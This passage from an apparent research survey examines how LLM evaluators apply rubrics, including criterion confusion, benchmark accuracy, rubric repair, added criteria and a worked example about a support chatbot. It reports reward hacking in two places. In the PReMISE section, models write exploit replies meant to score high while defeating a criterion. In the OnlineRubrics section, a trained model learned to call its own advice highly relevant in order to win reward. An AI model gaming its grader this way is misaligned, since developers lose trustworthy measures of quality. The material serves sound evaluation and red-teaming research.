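Active-Critic explains every score, and Xu and colleagues asked three people to rate the explanations for 150 news summaries. For each criterion, the raters answered four yes-or-no questions. They found the explanation clear in 98.8% of their answers, relevant to the criterion in 94.7%, consistent with the score in 96.1% and accurate about the text in 94.0%. Accuracy was lowest for explanations of coherence scores, at 85.3%. The raters rated the explanations as a whole about 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. They agreed with each other moderately well (Krippendorff's α = 0.65).

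The raters saw each criterion score next to its explanation and judged whether the two fitted together, not whether the score was right. If the evaluator gives a summary 60 for coherence because it jumps between events, that explanation can be clear, relevant, consistent and true even if the raters would have given the summary 85. Comparing the criterion scores with expert scores would have been a better test. SummEval contains expert scores for coherence, fluency and relevance, three criteria that Active-Critic also names, but the published correlations cover only the overall scores.

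It is also unclear how demanding the questions were. "The response is concise and efficiently conveys the main events" would seem accurate for many summaries. Swapping explanations between summaries with similar scores and checking whether the raters noticed would have shown how specific the explanations were. Active-Critic's comment that the summary about the Iowa chiropractor omitted no crucial information suggests that some praise was generic.

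Writing explanations did make Active-Critic's overall scores agree better with human ones, especially in the full version. This is another improvement in the overall score, and it could occur even if many of the criterion scores were wrong.

### Why overall scores cannot confirm criterion scores

Suppose the labelled data contain three summaries, and both their accuracy and their fluency are known.

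| Summary | Accuracy | Fluency | Human overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose also that the raters form their overall score as a weighted average, with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on fluency:

overall = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × fluency.

For summary A this gives 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2, whatever w is. The same happens with B and C, so every value of w from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly. A new summary that is fluent but false might score 1 for accuracy and 5 for fluency. Its predicted overall score would be w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 4w, which is 1 if the raters care only about accuracy, 5 if they care only about fluency, and 3 if they weigh the two equally. More examples like A, B and C would not narrow this range.

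A single example with different scores for accuracy and fluency can determine the weights. If a summary with 2 for accuracy and 4 for fluency gets an overall score of 2.5, then 4 − 2w = 2.5, so w = 0.75 and the new summary should get 2. Real raters are less exact. If the 2.5 could be off by 0.25 in either direction, w could be anywhere from 0.625 to 0.875 and the prediction for the new summary anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, so it would be safer to use several such examples.

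Knowing the weights is still not enough to validate the criterion scores. If accuracy and fluency count equally, a summary with an overall score of 3 could have 1 for accuracy and 5 for fluency, 3 for both, or 5 for accuracy and 1 for fluency. An evaluator that swapped the two scores on every summary would therefore match every overall score. The editor, relying on the accuracy scores, would then send clumsy but truthful summaries to the fact-checker and publish the fluent false ones.

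Human ratings of each criterion remove this ambiguity, as do outputs with a known fault in one quality, such as the two flawed guard summaries.

Active-Critic learns from one overall number per output, so its procedure would not reveal an inaccurate fluency score. The weights that Support Vector Rubrics learns from preference pairs have the same limitation, since a criterion that usually accompanies the real reason for a preference can receive the weight that reason should have. AutoCalibrate avoids the problem by fitting each criterion's definition to human scores on that criterion, but those scores take more work to collect.

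### Do evaluators keep written criteria apart?

Developer-written criteria have an advantage in criterion-by-criterion assessment because they are defined before the evaluation starts. People can rate the same outputs on the same criteria and check the evaluator's scores one by one. With inferred criteria, they can do this only after the model has written the criteria. Scores that can be checked may still be inaccurate, for example if an evaluator lets a general impression of an output affect every score. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it may have influenced SummEval's crowd workers.

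*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such confusion on SummEval. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with the experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the same one. Its scores on the four criteria also mostly correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' did. Good summaries tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation is correct, which is why the comparison with the experts matters.

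For a more direct test, they took 1,000 good texts and changed each in 18 ways, most meant to damage a particular quality. One text says that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian considers other brands better than Apple. The contradictory version is written in equally good English, but in it Brian calls Apple the best brand and warns against Samsung. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and changed texts from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria with detailed definitions. The table shows how far its average scores fell for some of the changes, with the targeted criterion in bold.

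| Change to the text | Fluency | Grammaticality | Coherence | Informativeness | Freedom from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | **3.65** | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | **3.68** |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One sentence missing | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | **0.11** | 0.05 |

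Texts that contradicted the source scored 2.78 points lower for grammar, although their grammar was fine. The grammaticality scores alone would therefore have suggested, wrongly, that these texts were full of mistakes. Spelling mistakes had a narrower effect, and unsupported details lowered fluency by only 0.27, so scores on different criteria did not always fall together. The last two rows show a different failure: GPT-3.5's scores barely changed on any criterion when sentences were shuffled or missing, even on the one that should have fallen.

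Hu and colleagues had 40 annotators check which criteria each change should affect. With the detailed definitions, the annotators' verdicts matched the intended effects in up to 94.4% of cases, although this check covered only four of the original texts. The definitions are therefore unlikely to explain the confusion. The late 2023 version of GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended faults but worse at keeping its judgments of unrelated criteria unchanged.

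Better instructions helped little. GPT-3.5 gave almost the same scores whether a definition was long or short, though its scores on different criteria were somewhat more alike with the short ones. Telling it to rely only on the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. Bad grammar and contradictions strongly affected the scores even when the prompt contained no criterion, which suggests that the models applied their own standards in every task. Both models are now old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current ones.

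### One impression or five judgements?

Feuer and colleagues looked for the same problem in comparisons of chatbot answers. They had four models compare pairs of answers to 500 difficult questions. The models judged each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93 in one of the two settings.

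*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, examined GPT-4o in more detail. It applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgements on each of the same five criteria, looking for a few hidden variables that could make several scores rise and fall together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Together with the loadings on the other two factors, these imply a correlation of about 0.85 between correctness and completeness, and 0.81 between correctness and style. Correctness barely correlated with conciseness and correlated only weakly with safety, at about 0.18. GPT-4o therefore seems to have made roughly three separate judgements, and a user could not rely on it to tell a correct answer from a well-presented one.

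Neither analysis compares these correlations with human scores on the same criteria. Stronger chatbots usually write answers that are both more correct and better presented, so careful human raters would also have produced a high correlation. Hu and colleagues' altered texts avoid this problem because the researchers knew which quality they had damaged.

The models in the 2025 experiment also differed greatly in how well the criterion scores explained their overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. Without reasoning, the unexplained share for DeepSeek rose to between 87% and 91%.

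These figures probably overstate how often the models ignored their own criterion scores. The prompt asked them to consider how much each criterion should count for each kind of question, but Feuer and colleagues mainly fitted one formula to all the questions. That formula would leave some variation unexplained if a model sensibly gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in fiction. Their procedure also recorded a tie whenever it could not extract an answer. Still, these effects seem too small to account for a share near 90%.

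Scoring each criterion separately changed the raw scores considerably but left the ranking of the chatbots the same. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to rank chatbots, but whether an answer gets a 2 or a 4 for completeness depends on how the developer arranged the prompt.

### How often is a verdict on one criterion right?

RubricEval, the benchmark of single pass-or-fail verdicts, tests criterion scores as measurements. To select the cases, Pan and colleagues had four models apply whole lists of criteria to real outputs and discarded every verdict on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case was classed as easy. If not, two reasoning models read the arguments and judged the case, which was classed as hard only if those two agreed.

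Even the easy cases had once caused disagreement, so accuracy should be higher on everyday criteria than on this benchmark. On the hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, little better than guessing and far behind GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, which were released around the same time.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of criterion. Across easy and hard cases, GPT-4o judged 79.0% of tone criteria correctly, but only 61.3% of criteria on the order of items. The open model gpt-oss-120b was most accurate on order (94.7%) and least accurate on staying in an assigned role (81.6%). A developer who knows only an evaluator's average accuracy could therefore trust it on the kind of criterion it judges worst.

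Errors like these can change what a criterion score seems to measure. Pan and colleagues had three models check one small model's answers against the requirements of another benchmark. When each model read the whole checklist and answered without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored the answers at 55% and GPT-4o scored them at 80%. When the models reasoned and checked each criterion in a separate call, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

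Separate calls also improved accuracy on RubricEval, from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 with reasoning. But how the benchmark was built exaggerates this benefit. RubricEval kept only criteria on which models had disagreed when reading whole checklists, and it took the correct answers for the easy cases from separate calls.

### Grading essays on six criteria

Graded scales are harder still, because the evaluator must know where one level ends and the next begins. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on 258 essays by learners of English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as grammar, which gave 1,548 scores to predict. The researchers tested three recent, inexpensive language models, which judged one criterion per call, and Perplexity's Decider, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted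 answer and writes no text.

| Grader | Scores that matched the human label exactly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| Decider, most probable level | 47.1% |
| Decider, average level, rounded | 51.0% |
| One human rater against the other | 51.4% |

Two of the language models did worse than chance, since picking one of the five levels at random would match 20% of the labels. The models were much too strict. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36.3% of the labels, but no more than 4.2% of the scores from any of the three models.

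Part of this strictness comes from how the researchers set up the test. When the two raters differed by one level, as they did in 46.8% of cases, the researchers used the higher level as the label. The criteria given to the models also described level 5 as "native-like facility", a phrase that the original rubric uses only for the top overall score. A model that applied this phrase literally would rarely give a learner's essay a 5. The Decider was given the same wording and did far better, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not establish why.

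A consistent offset is less harmful than a confused criterion, because an evaluator that marks every essay one level too low can still rank the essays correctly. But the offset matters to a school that requires a 4 in grammar. The human raters had training and may have followed conventions that the written scale leaves out. A few sample essays for each level could convey those conventions. The researchers suggest testing this, but they gave the models no examples.

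Agreement between models would not have revealed the problem. On the essays, the three language models and Jev, another decision model, had an average agreement of 0.38 with one another but 0.18 with the human labels. The human raters reached 0.50 on this measure, a form of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The evaluators also agreed with one another more than with people on the other six datasets with graded scales. This remained true when the language models judged all the criteria together, reasoned for longer, or were replaced by more expensive models from the same companies.

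On two of those datasets, even a fairly high match with human criterion scores can be misleading. On ratings of chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, a constant prediction was right 60.0% of the time, while the three language models were right 39.2% to 54.6% of the time. On long answers to everyday questions, the language models matched 65.0% to 71.6% of the labels, but a prediction based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%.

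The human labels may be part of the difficulty. In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness ratings. A reply's correctness may determine how helpful it is, or the raters may have let one judgement influence the other. Either way, an evaluator could base its correctness scores on an overall assessment of each reply and still agree closely with the human correctness ratings.

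## How can written and inferred criteria be combined and checked?

A developer who has a rubric can use human labels to fix it, or leave it unchanged and add criteria. If there is no rubric, the developer can have a model draft criteria from the outputs and then edit them. A recent system implements each of these three approaches, but two of the three systems take their new criteria from a model's own comparisons rather than from human labels.

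### Repairing a rubric with preference labels

PReMISE, the method from Roy and colleagues, audits a rubric by checking whether each criterion is well formed, whether different models and repeated runs give the same verdicts, whether the scores predict which outputs people preferred, and whether a bad output can earn a high score by exploiting the wording.

PReMISE uses human labels to repair a rubric that predicts poorly. It drops any criterion on which the preferred output does not usually score higher, which raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. However, the repaired rubric was narrower. On one of the four collections of preference pairs, the share of criteria that applied to a typical request fell from 58% to 34%.

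PReMISE rewrites criteria to close loopholes. For each criterion, one model writes 500 replies meant to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. An evaluator scores them from 0 to 10, and a third model checks whether the high-scoring ones are exploits. PReMISE then proposes edits from a fixed list, such as stating when the criterion applies or capping the score of a reply with a particular fault. For the chatbot that invented a 60-day return window, an edit might cap the score of any reply that states a policy the shop doesn't have. PReMISE accepts an edit only if it reduces successful exploits without lowering agreement between evaluators by more than a set tolerance.

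These edits reduced the share of successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between evaluators (Krippendorff's α) fell from 0.531 to 0.519. With no limit on the loss of agreement, the share fell to 29.9% and α to 0.488. The edits made under the limit barely changed accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, which went from 65.0% to 64.9%. A developer who tested only on ordinary pairs would therefore not have noticed the loopholes or seen that the edits had reduced exploits.

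The exploit rates are approximate. When three people reviewed 42 high-scoring replies, their majority verdict confirmed only 16 of the 22 that the checking model had called exploits. More importantly, Roy and colleagues tested both repairs only on rubrics that PReMISE had inferred. The method also accepts hand-written rubrics, but nobody has shown that it improves them. AutoCalibrate is better evidence that labels can improve the wording, because it refits the definition of a criterion that the developer has named.

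A repaired rubric may not improve accuracy over having no rubric. With Kimi K2.5 as the evaluator, one set-up reached 70.5% accuracy with or without the repaired rubric, and with the smaller Qwen3-32B, accuracy was lower with the repaired rubric than with none. People can still read the rubric to see what the evaluator is supposed to reward, but a developer should measure how much accuracy is lost by using it.

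### Adding criteria to the written ones

OnlineRubrics keeps every criterion that people wrote and adds others during a model's training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, built it because written rubrics tend to list what a good answer contains and cover much less of what it should avoid. In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

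Such gaps matter more in training, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. In an earlier project that Rezaei and colleagues cite, a model learned to call its own advice highly relevant, and the grader often scored the advice accordingly.

For each request, OnlineRubrics works as follows:

1. The current model and an earlier version of it each write eight answers.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
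3. The same model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the weighted score becomes the training reward.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, performed after training with different rubrics. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are how often a model evaluator picked Qwen's answers over a reference model's. The first four rows come from training on general requests and the last two from training on science and maths.

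| | Before training | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics | Human-written plus added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.0% | 39.5% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| Score on human-written test rubrics, general | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Score on human-written test rubrics, expert | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
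| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.2% | 38.1% |

The added criteria improved every result, but the gain on AlpacaEval fell from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjustment for answer length. Much of the unadjusted gain may come from longer answers, which model evaluators tend to score higher.

The scores on the test rubrics are more convincing because people wrote all the criteria in them. The added criteria therefore helped the model do what people had asked for on new requests. But adding one fixed list of general requirements to every human-written rubric lowered the general score from 61.0 to 59.4, so extra criteria alone were not enough.

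Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the written criteria and some missing ones. The error in each training step then has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If those weights add up to 5, finding a criterion with a weight of 3 cuts the limit by 60%. But the argument assumes that people care about the new criterion and that its weight is right. OnlineRubrics has no human labels to confirm either assumption, and the experiments measured the trained model, not how well the evaluator agreed with people.

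### Letting a model draft and people edit

Attune, the system in *Who's Keeping Score?*, starts without a rubric. The user describes the task, and a model compares about a quarter of all pairs of texts, giving reasons for each choice. The model then condenses the reasons into a list of criteria. A program finds the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons and derives rules to describe each score level. The user can delete or add criteria, edit a rule, or drag a text to a different score.

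The researchers tested Attune with eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation. In one-hour sessions, each expert spent 35 to 40 minutes on a scoring task close to their own field. They scored three to eight texts themselves to check Attune's results.

Five of the eight experts added one or two criteria. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child, and a teaching assistant added opening hooks and grammatical errors to a list for judging essays. Five deleted one to three criteria, usually because they were too specific or overlapped with others. One expert removed a criterion about indemnity clauses that applied to a single lease. Another removed "Addresses Both Sides" because the list already had separate criteria for positives and negatives.

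The experts rated both the quality of the scoring and their control over it at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the experts' edits made the scores more accurate. The experts accepted the draft quickly and rarely went back to the list of criteria. Some felt reassured that the list was complete when a criterion they added turned out to be false for every text. That result could equally mean that all the texts shared a weakness, or that the model couldn't recognise the quality the criterion described.

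In a separate test without users, written rules improved Attune's scoring more than a handful of labels did on all three tasks, although the researchers translated the rules into Attune's criteria by hand. On 86 simulated emergency patients, Attune's scores matched the clinicians' 60% of the time with no feedback, 63% with one correctly scored example per level, and 86% with the dataset's written rules. The figures were 18%, 43% and 58% on 500 school essays, and 56%, 57% and 62% on 500 products graded for relevance to a single search.

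People can also draft the criteria and have a model comment on them. *iRULER* (Bai, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) compared forms of feedback in an experiment where 36 people wrote rubrics. A model rated the rubrics' quality higher when the writers received structured feedback, with reasons and suggested changes for each weakness, than when they received simpler feedback. This doesn't show that evaluators using the higher-rated rubrics would agree better with people.

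### Why agreement between evaluators is not enough

Checking whether several models give the same scores with a rubric is less expensive than collecting human labels, but models can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with human experts. This happened on SummEval, one of three benchmarks on which Han and Kim had disputed requirements clarified without human labels. Across the three benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote 23 of the most disputed requirements, using the cases on which five models from three companies had disagreed and the reasons those models gave. As a control, it also rewrote 23 requirements chosen at random from the rest. Han and Kim used human labels only in the final test.

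The table shows the changes from the original guidelines, with 95% intervals. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's ρ for Topical-Chat.

| | Agreement between models (α) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
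| Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the rise in agreement between models on SummEval remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The control edits left that agreement almost unchanged, so choosing the disputed requirements mattered. But agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits on all three benchmarks. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, and they don't support using consensus as a substitute for labels.

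Clarifying a requirement can do harm if the clarification settles on the wrong meaning. Suppose three of five models had been reading the requirement as the raters did. After the clarification, all five agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among models to find unclear requirements, then using human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those requirements should mean.

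Models can also make the same mistake even when the rule is clear. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply broke the rule, but still marked the criterion as "met".

Agreement also doesn't show that a rubric is hard to exploit. In Roy and colleagues' audit, one set of inferred criteria had the second-highest agreement of six raw sources (α = 0.558) and the highest rate of successful exploits (51.7%). Auto-Rubric's criteria had the lowest agreement (0.319) and the lowest exploit rate (29.7%), but they applied to only 3% of requests in one collection, so the attacking model may have had little to exploit.

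### Errors inherited from raters and authors

The easily exploited criteria came from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), a method that is also useful for exposing undesirable patterns in labels. It searches for a short list of principles from which a model can reconstruct people's preferences. The model proposes principles that could explain each preference, and a program merges near-duplicates. For every pair of outputs, the model then decides whether each remaining principle is relevant and, if so, which output it favours. The program discards principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs and ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones.

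To look for bias, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often three of these principles matched the human choice and, in brackets, the share of pairs each one applied to.

| Prefer the response that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
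| uses a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

A program that ranks principles this way can easily turn a habit in people's choices into a rule. On PRISM's 7,490 pairs, the length principle is right about 4,190 times and wrong about 3,070 times, a net gain of 1,120. The principle favoring numbered lists matches people's choices more reliably but applies to fewer pairs, so its net gain is only about 570. The length principle therefore ranks higher, and an evaluator that follows it will reward padding. Some lists inferred from AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant responses.

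These results don't prove that people prefer length itself, since longer answers may be more complete and different lists of principles can explain the same choices. On AlpacaEval, 52.2% is within the range expected by chance. The principle about neutrality matches the choices of PRISM's raters but conflicts with those of Chatbot Arena's raters, so pooling the two sets of labels would produce a standard that suits neither group.

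Bare demonstrations would pass on the same habits, but nobody could see them there and delete them.

Findeis and colleagues also ran a version of the reversal test that Active-Critic lacks. They inferred principles from 65 AlpacaEval pairs with the preferences swapped, so that the worse answer was labeled as better. On other swapped pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. The labels must therefore have shaped the principles, but they may not have contributed much detail, because reversing all of GPT-4o's original verdicts would have scored about 73%. When the principles were not tested and filtered, performance fell on every dataset and was no better than chance on the swapped ones.

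Written criteria have the opposite weakness: as the limewater example shows, they miss whatever their authors overlooked.

### A worked example: evaluating a support chatbot

Suppose a shop wants to evaluate a chatbot that answers questions about orders and returns. The rules, labels and counts below are invented. Some steps have more evidence behind them than others, and no experiment covered in these sections has tested them all together.

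The shop starts by writing the rules that no customer's preference can override:

- The reply never states a policy that the shop doesn't have.
- It never asks for a password or a full card number.
- It passes any report of an injury to a member of staff.

A reply that breaks one of these rules scores 0, whatever its other merits. There is good reason not to infer such rules from examples: learned criteria have fallen short on safety, and Roy and colleagues say PReMISE is not meant for safety limits or hard policy rules. Which rules belong on the list is a matter of judgement.

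Next, the shop collects two kinds of labels. Customers choose the more helpful reply in each of 600 pairs. Staff mark broken rules in other replies, including 100 written to break a rule. Customers can't mark broken rules because they don't know the policies and may well prefer a reply that promises them an undeserved refund.

The shop uses 300 of the customers' pairs to infer criteria and fit weights, 100 to choose between versions of the evaluator, and 200 for the final test. It keeps pairs from the same conversation in the same group, so the test uses new conversations. Holding back labels for testing is standard practice, but the number to collect is largely a guess. Published methods have used from 65 pairs to more than 36,000.

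A model then proposes criteria from the 300 pairs, and an evaluator checks every reply against them.

| Proposed criterion | Pairs in which the replies differ | Preferred reply did better | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer what to do next | 180 | 126 (70%) | accept |
| Answers the question in the first two sentences | 150 | 93 (62%) | accept |
| Gives a longer explanation | 270 | 157 (58%) | reject |
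| Apologises for the problem | 120 | 62 (52%) | reject |
| Offers a refund | 60 | 45 (75%) | reject |

The shop can reject the criterion about apologies from the labels alone, since 52% is no better than chance. The criterion about refunds predicts customers' choices better than any other, so the labels give no reason to reject it. The shop rejects it because a refund should depend on the policy.

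To check the criterion about length, the shop takes the 110 pairs in which the replies differ in length but do equally well on the two accepted criteria. The longer reply won 56 of them, or 51%, so longer replies had probably been winning because they had more useful content. If the longer reply had still won 58%, customers might like length itself, and the shop would have to decide whether to cater to that preference.

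Experiments by Findeis and colleagues support testing each criterion against labels. The evidence for having a person review the criteria is weaker, because although Attune's users found omissions and redundancies, nobody measured the effect on accuracy. Those users readily accepted the model's draft, so it seems sensible for reviewers to write their own list before they see the model's.

The shop now fits weights to the two accepted criteria with logistic regression, which Roy and colleagues also use to measure how well a rubric's scores predict preferences. For replies A and B,

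probability that customers prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)).

Here d₁ is 1 if only A says what to do next, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The value d₂ is defined the same way for answering early. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If only A gives the next step and only B answers early, the exponent is −(0.9 − 0.5) = −0.4, and A has a 60% chance of being preferred. But if A also states a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days, it scores 0 and B wins.

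The evidence for fitting weights is mixed. Support Vector Rubrics lost 18.5 points of accuracy when all its selected criteria counted equally. In Roy and colleagues' audit, fitted weights predicted 68.5% of preferences with the repaired rubric, while evaluators that weighed the same criteria themselves predicted 68.6%. These two figures come from different test pairs and sets of evaluators, but they suggest that the main advantage of explicit weights may be that the shop can inspect them.

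For the final test, the shop excludes any held-out pair in which a reply breaks a rule, because the evaluator is supposed to overrule the customer in those cases. Suppose all 200 pairs remain. The new evaluator picks the preferred reply in 150, and the same model without a rubric does so in 140. They disagree on 34 pairs, of which the new evaluator gets 22 right and the model without a rubric gets 12. Two equally good evaluators would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so 200 pairs are too few to confirm a gain of five percentage points.

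The shop should test the rules separately on the replies that staff marked. Even if the evaluator catches all 100 deliberate violations, it could miss up to about 3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. It might also miss kinds of violations that the staff didn't think to write, so it is useful to have another model search for exploits as well, as Roy and colleagues do. The shop should also test the evaluator on replies that follow the rules, because an evaluator that rejected everything would catch every violation.

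Finally, the shop repeats the parts that a change affects. Because of criteria drift, it asks customers to judge the same 50 pairs again every few months, and if their choices have clearly shifted, it collects new labels and refits the weights. The shop also has to judge how often to do this. If it extends its return window to 60 days, it edits the policy that the first rule refers to and updates the staff's test replies. It can keep the customers' labels, except for pairs where a reply mentions the old window.
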